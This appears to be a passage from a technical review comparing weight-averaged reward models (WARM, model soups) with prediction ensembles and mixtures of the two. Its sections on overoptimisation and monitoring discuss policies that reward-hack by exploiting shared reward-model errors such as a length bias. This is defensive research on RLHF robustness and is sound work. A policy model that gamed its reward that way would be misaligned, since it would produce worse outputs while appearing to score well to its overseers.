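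The formula also assumes many members, but the direct comparisons with ensembles used two. With M members, the expected weight of a feature in the averaged network is p_j² + p_j(1 − p_j)/M. A feature that one run in ten learns has a weight of 0.1 in the ensemble. Its expected weight in the averaged network is 0.055 with two members and 0.025 with six, and it approaches 0.01 as M grows. An average of two members should therefore roughly halve the influence of memorised noise compared with an ensemble.

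### A worked example

Suppose a reward model can learn three features of equal size. Nine in ten training runs learn to recognise quality, every run learns to reward length, and one in ten memorises a particular piece of noise. These invented probabilities illustrate the formula of Ramé and colleagues. The percentages are each feature's share of the total weight.

| Feature | Probability of learning it | Ensemble | Weight average |
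|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.90 (45%) | 0.81 (44.5%) |
| Response length | 1.0 | 1.00 (50%) | 1.00 (55%) |
| Memorised noise | 0.1 | 0.10 (5%) | 0.01 (0.5%) |

The noise almost disappears, but the reward model now depends more on length than the ensemble does, and its reliance on quality hardly changes.

The benefit is greatest when many pieces of noise favour the same response. Suppose a good response competes with a bad one of the same length, and ten such pieces of noise favour the bad one. The ensemble scores the bad response 1.0 and the good one 0.9, so it chooses the bad one. The weight average scores the bad response 0.1 and the good one 0.81, so it chooses correctly.

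But the formula suppresses rare features whether they are good or bad. If only one run in five learns to check facts, fact-checking has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the weight average. Suppose a short, accurate, well-written summary competes with one whose only advantage is length. The ensemble scores the accurate summary higher, by 1.1 to 1.0, but the weight average scores the long one higher, by 1.0 to 0.85.

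### How literally to take the formula

This derivation includes no wrong labels. Every feature in it agrees with the true label, so it takes an additional assumption to say that rarely learned features are mostly noise. That assumption is plausible for random mistakes. Nothing systematic distinguishes a swapped pair, so a reward model can fit the wrong label only through some accidental detail, such as an unusual phrase, and different runs may use different details. However, all the members trained on the same swapped labels, so they may sometimes have used the same detail, and averaging would not remove that noise.

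The formula is also hard to believe for deeper networks. Ramé and colleagues note that if similar assumptions held at each of L layers, a feature's weight would be p_j^L. With 24 layers, a feature learned by 90% of runs would keep only 8% of its strength, while a feature learned by every run would keep all of it. A weight average that distorted scores this much should rank responses very differently from an ensemble, but with the original labels the two had nearly the same accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs.

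The likely reason is that fine-tuned members don't differ as sharply as the all-or-nothing switches do. We can relax that assumption by letting member i represent a feature with strength u_i in its body and v_i in its head. The ensemble gives the feature a weight equal to the mean of u_i·v_i, while the weight average multiplies the mean of u_i by the mean of v_i. The difference between these is the covariance of the two strengths:

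ensemble weight − averaged weight = Cov(u_i, v_i)

With all-or-nothing switches, the covariance is p_j(1 − p_j), which gives the original result. But if two members have strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 in both places, the ensemble's weight is 1.01 and the average's is 1, so averaging filters out almost nothing. Near-identical members give nearly the same scores whichever way we combine them, as the Taylor comparison also showed.

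If every member has the same head, the covariance is zero no matter how much their bodies differ. WARM's members all start with the same linear-probed head. If fine-tuning changes that head only a little, most of the filtering must happen between layers inside the body. The shared head makes the reward models easier to average, but it may reduce their resistance to noise.

Ramé and colleagues suggest that weight averaging would also make reinforcement learning more stable, because a reward model that relies less on accidental details should change its score less when a response changes slightly. They cite earlier research on smooth rewards to support this, but do not measure how smooth WARM's scores are.

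### Sharing good features, sharing bad ones

Lin and colleagues developed their model to explain a different result: averaging the weights of image classifiers often worked better than averaging their outputs when the test images were unlike the training images. They distinguished reliable features, which always indicate the right class, from spurious features, which do so in the training data but may fail elsewhere. For example, an animal's shape is reliable, and the background of its photograph is spurious.

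Combining two classifiers can give the right answer even when both are wrong. Suppose the training photographs show dogs with black fur on floors, cows on grass and camels with brown fur. Given a brown dog on grass, a classifier that relies on shape and background might score dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. One that relies on shape and fur might score them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but the mean scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combination chooses dog. Averaging halves the score from each spurious feature, because only one classifier relies on it, but leaves the score from shape unchanged, because both rely on it.

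If both classifiers learned the same feature, that feature counts four times as much in the weight average as one that only one of them learned, but only twice as much in an ensemble. This is the earlier difference between p and p², for two members. Whether it helps depends on which features the members share.

Lin and colleagues' accuracy formulas make this precise. Suppose each classifier learns n_v reliable and n_s spurious features, of which the two share v and s. Let q be the probability that a spurious feature's usual link to the class breaks, in which case the feature points to a random class. Under their assumptions, accuracy on unfamiliar data rises with these quantities:

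ensemble: [2(1 − q)n_s + 2n_v] / √(2n_s + 2s)

weight average: [(1 − q)(2n_s + 2s) + 2n_v + 2v] / √(2n_s + 14s)

The top line measures how strongly the features favour the right class on average, and the bottom line measures how much the spurious features can vary. The table uses the sizes from one of the paper's examples, with 5 reliable and 20 spurious features per classifier and q = 0.9. A single classifier has a value of 1.57.

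| Features that both classifiers learned | Ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| All reliable features, no spurious ones | 2.21 | 3.79 |
| All spurious features, no reliable ones | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| All features | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Weight averaging is much better than the ensemble when the classifiers share only reliable features, but worse than a single classifier when they share only spurious ones. Reward models from the same base model probably share some of both, so we can't use the theory to predict which method will work better.

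Lin and colleagues tested whether ensembling dilutes spurious features, using images of digits with 32 coloured patches. During training, each patch indicated the digit. When the patches' links to the digits broke 70% of the time, two separately trained networks classified 71.1% and 71.8% of images correctly, and their ensemble classified 78.6% correctly. With only one spurious colour feature, both networks learned it and the ensemble gained little. These results support the argument about diversity, but because the ensemble averaged outputs, they don't test the effect specific to averaging weights.

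### What averaging forgets

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested weight averaging on shortcuts they had planted. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In part of the training data, they inserted artificial words and let a simple rule about those words determine the label. For example, one rule depended on which of two words came first, and another on which appeared more often. Each model learned both its rule and the original task.

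When Zaman and colleagues averaged two models that had learned different rules, the average still judged reviews well but largely stopped following either rule. When the models shared one rule and each had also learned a different one, the average kept the shared rule, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the other two. An average of six models, each with a different rule, followed every rule at about chance level and judged ordinary reviews slightly but significantly better than the individual models.

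They found the same pattern in memorised text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 three times on different sets of 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were in all three sets. Their measure of memorisation is 1.00 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more. Each fine-tuned model scored about 0.22 on its own articles. The weight average of the three models scored about 0.66 on articles that only one model had seen, but 0.24 on the shared ones, so it had largely kept the text that all three had memorised.

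Zaman and colleagues' analysis of which weights mattered most also supports the assumption that shared features are in the same place. Different models tended to use similar weights for knowledge they shared and different weights for knowledge they did not.

These results are good evidence that weight averaging keeps what members share and weakens what they don't. They are weaker evidence about WARM, because Zaman and colleagues gave their models different training data, while WARM's members all learn from the same preference pairs. The comparison also leaves out prediction ensembles, which would weaken unshared rules too, so it doesn't show that weight averaging weakens those rules more than score averaging does.

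However, under the formula, a weakened feature can still decide a comparison if nothing stronger opposes it. This fits a result from Ramé and colleagues, who averaged one reward model trained only on helpfulness preferences with another trained only on harmlessness preferences and got a model that could judge both. In the film reviews, by contrast, the planted rules had to compete with each review's actual sentiment, which both models had learned to recognise.

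### Labelling mistakes that annotators share

The corruption experiment swapped labels at random, which adds no pattern for the members to learn. Many human labelling errors are systematic, such as when annotators fall back on length or bullet points to choose a response, and every member can easily learn that habit.

If a quarter of the labels are swapped at random, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss that does not memorise individual labels should learn to give an obviously better response a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.1 points. The swaps shrink that lead but leave the ranking correct. If annotators instead choose the longer response in most pairs where length and quality conflict, the model that best fits their labels ranks the longer response first in those pairs.

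Randomly swapped labels therefore harm rankings mainly when models memorise them, and what they memorise varies between runs. A consistent preference for length becomes an error that the runs share. Ramé and colleagues expect the average to keep such a preference. Their formula implies that it could grow slightly, because length gains influence as features learned by fewer runs lose it.

Correcting a shared preference requires changing what each reward model learns. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-it with longer and shorter versions of the same answers, and it favoured the longer version about three times in four. They added a term to the training loss based on how well a separate network could reconstruct the prompt from each answer. With this term, the reward model chose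 each version about equally often. They left WARM out of their comparison because it requires training several reward models, but a team could train several members with the new loss and average their weights.

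## How much diversity can be added before averaging fails?

Reward models fine-tuned from one base can differ in data order, training settings and starting checkpoint and still be safe to average. In experiments that added more diversity to image classifiers, averaging failed when the training settings varied too widely, and it lost accuracy when members started with different output layers. The WARM experiments never reached such a limit, so they don't show where it lies for reward models.

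### Small changes between runs

The smallest change a team can make is to vary the order in which each run sees the preference pairs. Early updates then differ slightly, and later updates build on those differences. Even this has a visible effect, since T5 reward models that shared a base and differed only in their seeds often preferred different responses.

Changing only the seed can also break the connection, as Juneja and colleagues found with some of their BERT classifiers for MNLI. Data order may not be the only cause, because the seed also set each classifier's initial classification head.

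Learning rate and dropout change more. A higher learning rate moves the weights further from the base, and dropout changes the noise in training. The learning rates in the WARM experiments spanned a factor of ten, but those of the pair that Ramé and colleagues tested at every mixing coefficient differed only by a factor of 2.5. The averages of up to ten members didn't collapse, and they presumably drew on the whole range, which is indirect evidence that the whole range is safe.

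Baklava starts the reward models from different supervised fine-tuning checkpoints. This adds almost no overhead, since a team only has to keep a few checkpoints it would otherwise delete. The runs only need to share the same pretraining, whereas model soups start every run from identical weights.

The added variety is modest, however. The 12,000-step checkpoint is the 8,000-step checkpoint trained for 4,000 more steps, so the two share all of pretraining and the first two thirds of the longer supervised run. Checkpoints from two separate supervised runs would probably differ more, but the published results for this pair don't cover that case.

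Model Ratatouille, which Ramé and others published in 2023 as a method for image classifiers, moves the starting points further apart. It fine-tunes copies of one pretrained network on different auxiliary tasks, fine-tunes each copy on the main task, and then averages the final weights. For reward models, one auxiliary task might be judging whether an article supports a summary. Ramé and colleagues present Baklava as an alternative that uses fewer resources and needs no auxiliary tasks.

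### Different data, annotators and objectives

Under all the changes so far, every member still learns from the same preference pairs. These changes can make run-specific errors more varied, but they can't do much about errors that come from the labels. Training members on different preference data could do more about those. If one group of annotators favours long answers and another doesn't, reward models trained on the two groups' labels won't share that preference to the same degree. Both models can still start from the same base model, so averaging their weights may still work.

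Ramé and colleagues suggest extending weight averaging to members trained on the labels of different annotators or clusters of annotators, but they don't test this. Their average of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model shows only that reward models trained on different preferences can sometimes be merged.

Research on other language tasks suggests that averaging can tolerate some diversity. Raffel and colleagues cite Gueta and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task also ended up close together in weight space. Interpolating between models for different tasks improved average performance across tasks. But Raffel and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Tam and colleagues in which merged models did worse as the number of tasks grew. Reward models trained on two sets of preferences about summaries are probably similar enough to merge, but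 those trained on preferences about summaries, computer code and medical advice may not be.

How a team divides its data matters as much as whether it divides the data at all. In the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues trained image classifiers on three random selections, each containing 80% of the data. Any two selections shared about four fifths of their images, yet classifiers trained on different selections were more diverse than classifiers trained on the same one, and their weights could still be averaged. Random selections of preference pairs would contain the same annotators' habits in the same proportions, so every member would learn them. To weaken the influence of those habits, a team would have to divide the pairs by annotator, which leaves each member with less data.

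Members can also differ in their training objective. On the artworks test, the DiWA experiments averaged some classifiers trained with the ordinary loss, others trained with Mixup (which blends training images) and others trained with Coral (which makes features from different kinds of image more alike). Averages that included all three objectives reached 68.4%, compared with 67.3% to 67.8% for those that used only one. Reward models could be varied in the same way, by training some members with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and others with an extra term, such as the one Lu and colleagues used against length bias.

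With these wider differences, if weight averaging dilutes features that few members learn, as the simplified feature model implies, a member trained on labels from unusually careful annotators may add less to a weight average than to an ensemble.

### Where averaging broke in image classifiers

Ramé and colleagues measured the diversity of two classifiers by dividing the number of test images that only one of them got wrong by the number that both got wrong. If there are 100 images that both got wrong and 50 that only one got wrong, the ratio is 0.5. For more than two classifiers, they averaged the ratio over all pairs.

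They then averaged the weights of two to nine classifiers and compared the result with the members' mean accuracy on artworks. The gain rose with diversity, and it rose faster with more members, as the factor (M − 1)/M in the error formula predicts. With nine members, a 0.1 increase in the ratio was associated with a gain about three percentage points larger. A second measure of diversity, based on the networks' internal features instead of their mistakes, gave the same pattern.

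This gain is relative to the members' accuracy, so it can grow while the final accuracy falls. Some groups also came from a single training run and others from separate runs, so the groups may differ in more than diversity.

To find the limit, Ramé and colleagues relaxed two conditions separately. One was the shared output layer, as in the comparison described earlier for 20 members. The other was the narrow range of settings. These are the accuracies on artworks with 60 members:

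| Starting output layer | Range of settings | Weight average | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | narrow | 67.7% | 66.5% |
| Different | narrow | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Shared | wide | 59.5% | 64.7% |

A single classifier trained with narrow settings and chosen by validation accuracy reached 62.9%, so using different output layers reduced the benefit of weight averaging without removing it. Wide settings made the weight average worse than that single classifier. They lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 1.8 points, which suggests that some members were individually less accurate. But they lowered the weight average's accuracy by 8.2 points, so most of that loss came from averaging incompatible weights.

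The narrow range had learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.00005 and a fixed batch size of 32 images. The wide range had learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, batch sizes from 8 to 45, and much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. Dropout varied from 0% to 50% in both ranges, so it can't explain the collapse.

Ramé and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers by how much their learning rates differed. Pairs whose rates differed more made more varied mistakes, but when the rates differed too much, the weight average stopped matching the ensemble.

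WARM's tenfold range of learning rates lies between the fivefold and roughly thirtyfold ranges in these tests. This comparison is only a loose guide, because a safe learning rate depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. A team that wants more variety could probably widen the range of dropout rates more safely than the range of learning rates, though the evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

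### Leaving out members that hurt the average

A team can test which members fit together while building the average, using greedy selection, a method Wortsman and colleagues introduced for model soups. It starts with the member that has the highest validation accuracy, then tries the others in descending order of accuracy and keeps each one only if adding it does not lower the averaged model's validation accuracy. A member separated from the others by a loss barrier would lower that accuracy, so it would normally be left out.

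In the DiWA experiments, greedy selection helped when some runs had gone badly. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, it raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5%. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 87.9%. Mean accuracy over five benchmarks was 67.0% with greedy selection and 66.8% without it. When the members started from a linear-probed output layer, the means were 67.5% with greedy selection and 67.6% without it.

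Greedy selection can hurt performance on unfamiliar images because the validation images resemble the training images, so a member that helps only on unfamiliar images gets dropped. Reward models have the same problem if a team selects them on ordinary held-out preference pairs, since a member may be valuable because it gives low scores to odd responses that only an optimised policy would write.

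Small gains are also hard to detect. If adding a member changes the ranking of 5% of 2,000 validation pairs, the change in accuracy has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, while the whole gain in WARM's pairwise tests was at most 0.7 points. With so few pairs, greedy selection can reliably reject a member that ruins the average, but it would choose among the rest largely by chance.

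### Rearranging networks so that they match

Greedy selection works within the limit on how different the members can be before averaging fails. Permutation alignment is meant to raise that limit by reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's, since two networks can arrange the same calculation differently. In the earlier example with two hidden units, swapping network B's units turns it into network A, so averaging the two gives network A again.

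Large networks need an algorithm to find the right order. Raffel and colleagues describe three from *Git Re-Basin*, a 2022 paper by Ainsworth and colleagues. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units that respond most alike. If z_A(x) and z_B(x) are the two networks' activations in one layer, it looks for the permutation P that minimises

sum over inputs of ‖z_A(x) − P z_B(x)‖²

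Weight matching pairs units with similar weights and uses no input data. The best order of units in one layer depends on the order in the neighbouring layers, so the algorithm adjusts one layer at a time and repeats. The third method searches directly for the permutation that gives the lowest loss barrier.

Reordering units is not enough for transformers. Their attention layers decide how strongly one word should draw on another by multiplying a query, W_Q x, by a key, W_K x′. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W_Q with R W_Q and W_K with R⁻ᵀ W_K (R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of R's inverse) leaves the product unchanged in a basic attention layer:

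(R W_Q x)ᵀ (R⁻ᵀ W_K x′) = (W_Q x)ᵀ (W_K x′)

A layer has finitely many orderings but infinitely many such matrices, so Theus and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, extended the approach to this larger set of symmetries. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies when different attention weights compute the same function and applies the results to linear connectivity. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight-line connections typically fail between unaligned networks but often appear once researchers account for the symmetries.

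If weight alignment worked well enough, a team could average reward models from separate bases and remove some of the error that models from the same base share. But these methods were not designed for reward models, and joining two language models with little loss in text prediction would not show that the methods work for reward models too. Averaging improved ranking accuracy by less than a point in WARM's tests, so even a small loss from imperfect alignment could cancel the benefit.

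Alignment can match features that both networks have learned but arranged differently. Even a better algorithm can't match a feature that only one base model has learned, because the other has no counterpart. Such features may be a large part of why the two base models make different mistakes. Standard alignment also needs networks of the same architecture, which rules out most combinations of reward models from different developers.

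### More variety through pruning

Another approach is to push models fine-tuned from the same base further apart while keeping them in the same basin. Chung, An and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, with a network that locates cars, pedestrians and other objects using a vehicle's cameras. Ordinary fine-tunes of this network were so similar that averaging them brought almost no improvement.

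Chung and colleagues marked the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer as candidates for removal. For each of three copies of the network, they set a random share of those candidates to zero and then fine-tuned the copy with a random learning rate. Each copy therefore recovered from losing a different set of weights. Fine-tuning could also update the zeroed weights, so all three copies were complete networks again when the researchers averaged them.

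Detection precision for the smaller of two networks stayed flat along the lines between the copies, with no sign of a barrier. On clean images, precision rose from 0.278 for an ordinary weight average to 0.282. On images with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects, mean precision rose from 0.191 to 0.197. A single pruned and retrained copy reached only 0.278 on clean images, which suggests that the improvement came from averaging and not from pruning alone. Marking 30% of the weights instead of 20% lowered precision to 0.279, so the useful range was narrow.

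The evidence for greater diversity is the distance between the copies' weights, which roughly tripled for the smaller network. Distance is a poor guide to whether networks make different mistakes, and Chung and colleagues did not measure how often the copies were wrong on the same inputs. Their other measure, the cosine similarity between the weights, barely changed, from 0.914 to 0.912. For weight vectors of equal length, that change would increase the distance by only about 1%. Either the pruned copies had much larger weights, which would be odd for copies of one network, or the two figures are not measurements of the same thing.

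The experiment still suggests that a team may be able to vary the members more without creating a barrier, but its gains were small, and it used an object detector, which is very different from a reward model.

### Two measurements before merging

Anyone merging reward models can check both requirements directly. The test data should differ from the training data and include responses that a policy generated while optimising a reward model, because mistakes on those responses are the most harmful.

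The connectivity check averages two members' weights equally and compares the resulting model's ranking accuracy with the mean of the two members' accuracies. It tests the midpoint because that is the model the team would use. Accuracy doesn't show whether averaging has shrunk the scores, so it is also worth comparing the typical score gap between preferred and rejected responses.

The diversity check asks how often the same two members rank a pair wrongly together. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and q the share of pairs that both get wrong. The correlation between their errors is

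(q − e₁e₂) / √( e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂) )

Suppose two members each get 24% of pairs wrong. If both are wrong on 20% of pairs, the correlation between their errors is 0.78. If both are wrong on 12%, it is 0.34. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6%.

No fixed value separates a high error correlation from a low one, so it is useful to compare against a reward model of similar accuracy from another base, if one is available. If two members' errors correlate with each other hardly more than with that model's errors, sharing a base reduces diversity only a little. The test labels need to be accurate, because a wrong label makes two correct models appear to share an error. They should also come from a more reliable source than the training labels, or a preference that all the annotators share won't count as an error.

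Both checks take little compute. Ten members form 45 pairs, so scoring every member and midpoint on 5,000 test pairs takes 550,000 forward passes, about half as many as one reinforcement learning run of the size described earlier. The 5,000 test pairs are enough to detect a barrier of one percentage point, but not to measure gains as small as WARM's.

| | Errors weakly correlated | Errors strongly correlated |
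|---|---|---|
| **Midpoint accuracy holds** | Average the weights | Averaging is safe but gains little |
| **Midpoint accuracy drops** | Keep the models separate and average their scores | Keep the better model |

When the midpoint between two members performs well and their errors are weakly correlated, the team should still test the average of all the members, because it can perform poorly even if every pair averages well.

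If accuracy doesn't drop at the midpoint between two members' weights but their errors are strongly correlated, more runs of the same kind won't help. An ensemble of these members would gain little too, so the team needs a different source of diversity, such as other annotators, another objective or another base model.

If there is a drop at the midpoint and the members' errors are weakly correlated, combining the members can correct some errors, but their weights aren't compatible enough to average. Averaging their scores keeps that benefit but takes more compute to run. If the members share a base, the team can instead retrain them with a common linear-probed head and a narrower range of learning rates, although this may also make their errors more alike.

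Networks A and B are the extreme case in which averaging their weights fails even though their errors are strongly correlated. Aligning the weights of such models first could make them safe to average, but the result would be little better than the model the team already has.

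## When is a prediction ensemble, or a mixture of the two, the better choice?

A prediction ensemble is better when a team has several good pretrained bases and enough compute to run a reward model from each. A mixture averages the weights of models that share a base, then averages the scores across bases. It should remove much of the same error with far fewer forward passes than an ensemble of all the models.

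Ramé and colleagues note two limits of weight averaging. It can't combine members with different architectures or pretraining, and it returns only one score, so it can't show how much its members disagree. The first limit probably matters more, because using disagreement to adjust the reward has had mixed results, and a team can still measure disagreement separately.

### Scoring rules that penalise disagreement

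A prediction ensemble normally averages its members' scores, but it can also use a more cautious rule. It can take the lowest score, so that a response scores high only if every member scores it high, or it can subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. Suppose four members score a response at 1 and a fifth overrates it at 6, while all five score a second response at 1.5. The first response wins under the mean, by 2 to 1.5. The second wins under the minimum, by 1.5 to 1, and under the mean minus the standard deviation, by 1.5 to 0.

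Unlike the mean, these rules need a correction for arbitrary offsets in the members' scores. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so each member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a constant. These offsets never change which response has the highest mean, but they can change which has the highest minimum. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 2 and 3, and another scores them at 2 and −1. The minimums are 2 and −1, so the ensemble chooses A. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores leaves its loss unchanged, but the minimums become 2 and 3, both from the first member, and the ensemble chooses B. With two members, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the minimum, so it has the same problem.

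Eisenstein and colleagues limited the offsets by adding a penalty to the training loss:

L(w) + η · mean over all pairs of ( r(x⁺; w) + r(x⁻; w) )²

They set η to 0.01. The penalty pulls a pair's two scores toward opposite values, such as 1 and −1, but lets either response score higher. It can still conflict with the preferences. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, A should score higher than C, but both pairs' scores can sum to zero only if A and C score the same. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this penalty on a reward model that judges answers about images as well as text. The model's accuracy generally fell as they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1. A team could avoid this loss of accuracy by correcting the offsets after training, for example by subtracting each member's average score over several responses to the same prompt. In best-of-n sampling,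 the n responses already provide that average.

### How much the cautious rules help

The rules gave similar win rates in the T5 experiments. These are the results for ensembles of five reward models with separate bases, using best of 64 for TL;DR and best of 32 for Helpfulness:

| Scoring rule | TL;DR, 220 million parameters | TL;DR, 3 billion | Helpfulness, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
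| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The differences between the rules look larger next to the ensemble's gain over a single reward model. On Helpfulness, the mean improved on a single model by 3.7 points and the minimum by only 1.3. Averaging the scores of five fine-tunes of one base gave 80.5%, better than any of the other three rules achieved with five separate bases. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on TL;DR, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance was a bigger problem.

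Penalizing disagreement had mixed results in reinforcement learning, where it might be more useful because the policy moves further from the preference data. On Helpfulness with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the evaluator's score from 0.04 to 0.24 for the fine-tune ensemble but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for the pretrain ensemble. On TL;DR with the largest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, it lowered the fine-tune ensemble's score from 2.36 to 2.17 and left the pretrain ensemble's almost unchanged.

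One likely reason is that a penalty on disagreement favours whatever the members agree on, including their shared mistakes. Suppose three members all score a padded summary at 2 and score a better one at 3, 3 and 1.5. The better summary has the higher mean, 2.5, but subtracting the standard deviation lowers its score to 1.8, while the padded summary stays at 2 and ranks first.

*Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found more benefit from cautious rules. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, that study used synthetic labels, while theirs used preferences from human annotators. This could explain much of the difference. When a reward model both labels the data and serves as the standard of quality, the labels contain no human habits that contradict that standard. More of the remaining error then differs between ensemble members, so their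 disagreement can reveal it.

The two groups also measured the trade-off between reward and KL divergence differently. Coste and colleagues tracked both during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength. A policy taken from the middle of a run may earn less reward than is possible at the same KL divergence, so with the first method, a difference in training progress can look like a difference in the reward model's robustness.

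### Using the variance to limit the policy

Banerjee and colleagues left the mean score alone and scaled the KL penalty by the variance of the members' scores. The best policy under their theoretical version of this rule is

π(response) ∝ π₀(response) · exp( mean score / (β · variance) )

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling the variance therefore has the same effect as halving the score.

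Offsets don't explain all the disagreement between the ten members. The paper's appendix also compares the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, which offsets can't affect, and these varied substantially between members. But the variance that scaled the penalty came from raw scores, so it could include offsets unrelated to reliability.

The scaled penalty reduced the variance in reward across 80 policies from 0.076 to 0.012. The mean reward was 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the scaled one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lower variance is useful to a team that can do only one training run and wants to avoid a bad result.

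Banerjee and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version, that scaling by variance never increases the chance of ending up below the starting policy. In the proof, that chance depends only on the direction the policy moves, so the benefit doesn't come from taking smaller steps. But the proof assumes that errors average to zero and are independent from one response to the next, and a reward model's preference for long answers breaks both assumptions.

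### Measuring disagreement without an ensemble

A team that averages weights still has the original members on disk, so it can use them to monitor training. The weight average supplies the reward at every step, and the members only occasionally score a sample of the policy's responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues took a similar measurement. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on TL;DR, they sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. A team could treat a sharp fall as a sign that the policy is producing outputs its reward model can't score reliably.

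Monitoring takes little extra compute. If six members score 2,000 responses after every 1,000 steps of an 8,000-step run, they add 96,000 forward passes, about a tenth of the million or so that the run already needs. Members fine-tuned from the same base model can reveal only errors specific to individual fine-tuning runs, so at least one monitor should come from another base. Even then, monitoring won't detect errors that all the members share.

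### Reward models built on different bases

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models on the same seven sets of preferences and averaged their scores. One was built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the other on InternVL3-8B, which come from different developers and read both images and text. The table shows mean accuracy on three benchmarks that include images and two that use only text.

| Reward model | With images | Text only |
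|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Both, plus Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 82.7% |

The ensemble scored 1.6 points above the better of its two models on the image benchmarks, but 0.4 points below the better one on text. Each model was strong where the other was weak, so the ensemble did fairly well at both. Adding Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, raised text accuracy by two points. Zhang and colleagues credit this gain to greater diversity, but it may simply be that Qwen3-8B is better at judging text, since they had already found that text-only models beat image-reading ones on those benchmarks.

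Weighting Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 by their accuracy on 1,000 validation pairs did worse than the plain mean, with 81.2% on the image benchmarks and 77.6% on text.

A second combination, of Qwen2.5-VL and its predecessor Qwen2-VL, suggests that the bases don't have to be very different. Averaged over the three image benchmarks, this ensemble beat the mean accuracy of its members by 2.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the pair from different developers. But Zhang and colleagues didn't combine two fine-tunes of one base, so their results don't show how much of either gain came from using different bases.

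They measured these gains on fixed sets of responses. For reinforcement learning, they used a single reward model to save compute, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ensemble would have resisted reward hacking better. Variety doesn't guarantee resistance, since *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found reward hacking even with four evaluators from different families.

The text results also show that adding a weaker base can do harm. If two reward models have independent errors with mean squares v₁ and v₂, their average has a mean squared error of (v₁ + v₂)/4, which is lower than v₁ only if v₂ is less than three times v₁. When the errors are positively correlated, v₂ has to be even lower.

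### Averaging weights within bases and scores across them

The two methods can work together. A team fine-tunes each of K bases M times, averages the weights of the M fine-tunes of each base, and then averages the scores of the K resulting models. Each weight average has a variance of about B + W/M, where B is the base-shared part and W the run-specific part. If the bases are independent, averaging their scores divides this by K:

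remaining variance = B/K + W/(KM)

Scoring a response takes K forward passes. With B = W = 0.5 and ten fine-tuning runs in total, the options are:

| Bases | Fine-tunes per base | Forward passes | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |

The run-specific part is 0.05 in every row because each design averages over ten runs, so only the base-shared part changes. Adding a second base removes 0.25, more than the next eight bases remove together. The first two rows become 0.58 and 0.31 with the shares estimated earlier for the largest T5 models on TL;DR (B = 0.53 and W = 0.47), so the conclusion hardly changes.

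The formula treats weight averaging as if it matched score averaging exactly, and it leaves out the common error, including any mistakes that all the bases share.

The scores need to be on a similar scale before a team averages them, because a model whose scores vary more has more influence on the mean. Weight averaging may shrink the scores of one base more than those of another. A simple correction is to divide each model's scores by its typical gap between preferred and rejected responses, measured on the same held-out pairs.

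The mixture also gives a more useful measure of disagreement. With five fine-tunes per base, the expected variance between weight averages is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Five sixths of that comes from error shared by fine-tunes of the same base, which adding more fine-tunes would not remove. Between single fine-tunes of different bases, this shared error accounts for only half of the variance. With just two bases, though, the variance estimate for any one response is very noisy.

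The case for the mixture rests on this arithmetic. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of reward models that share one base model, while Eisenstein and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models built on different base models. None of them combined the two steps.

### Choosing a design

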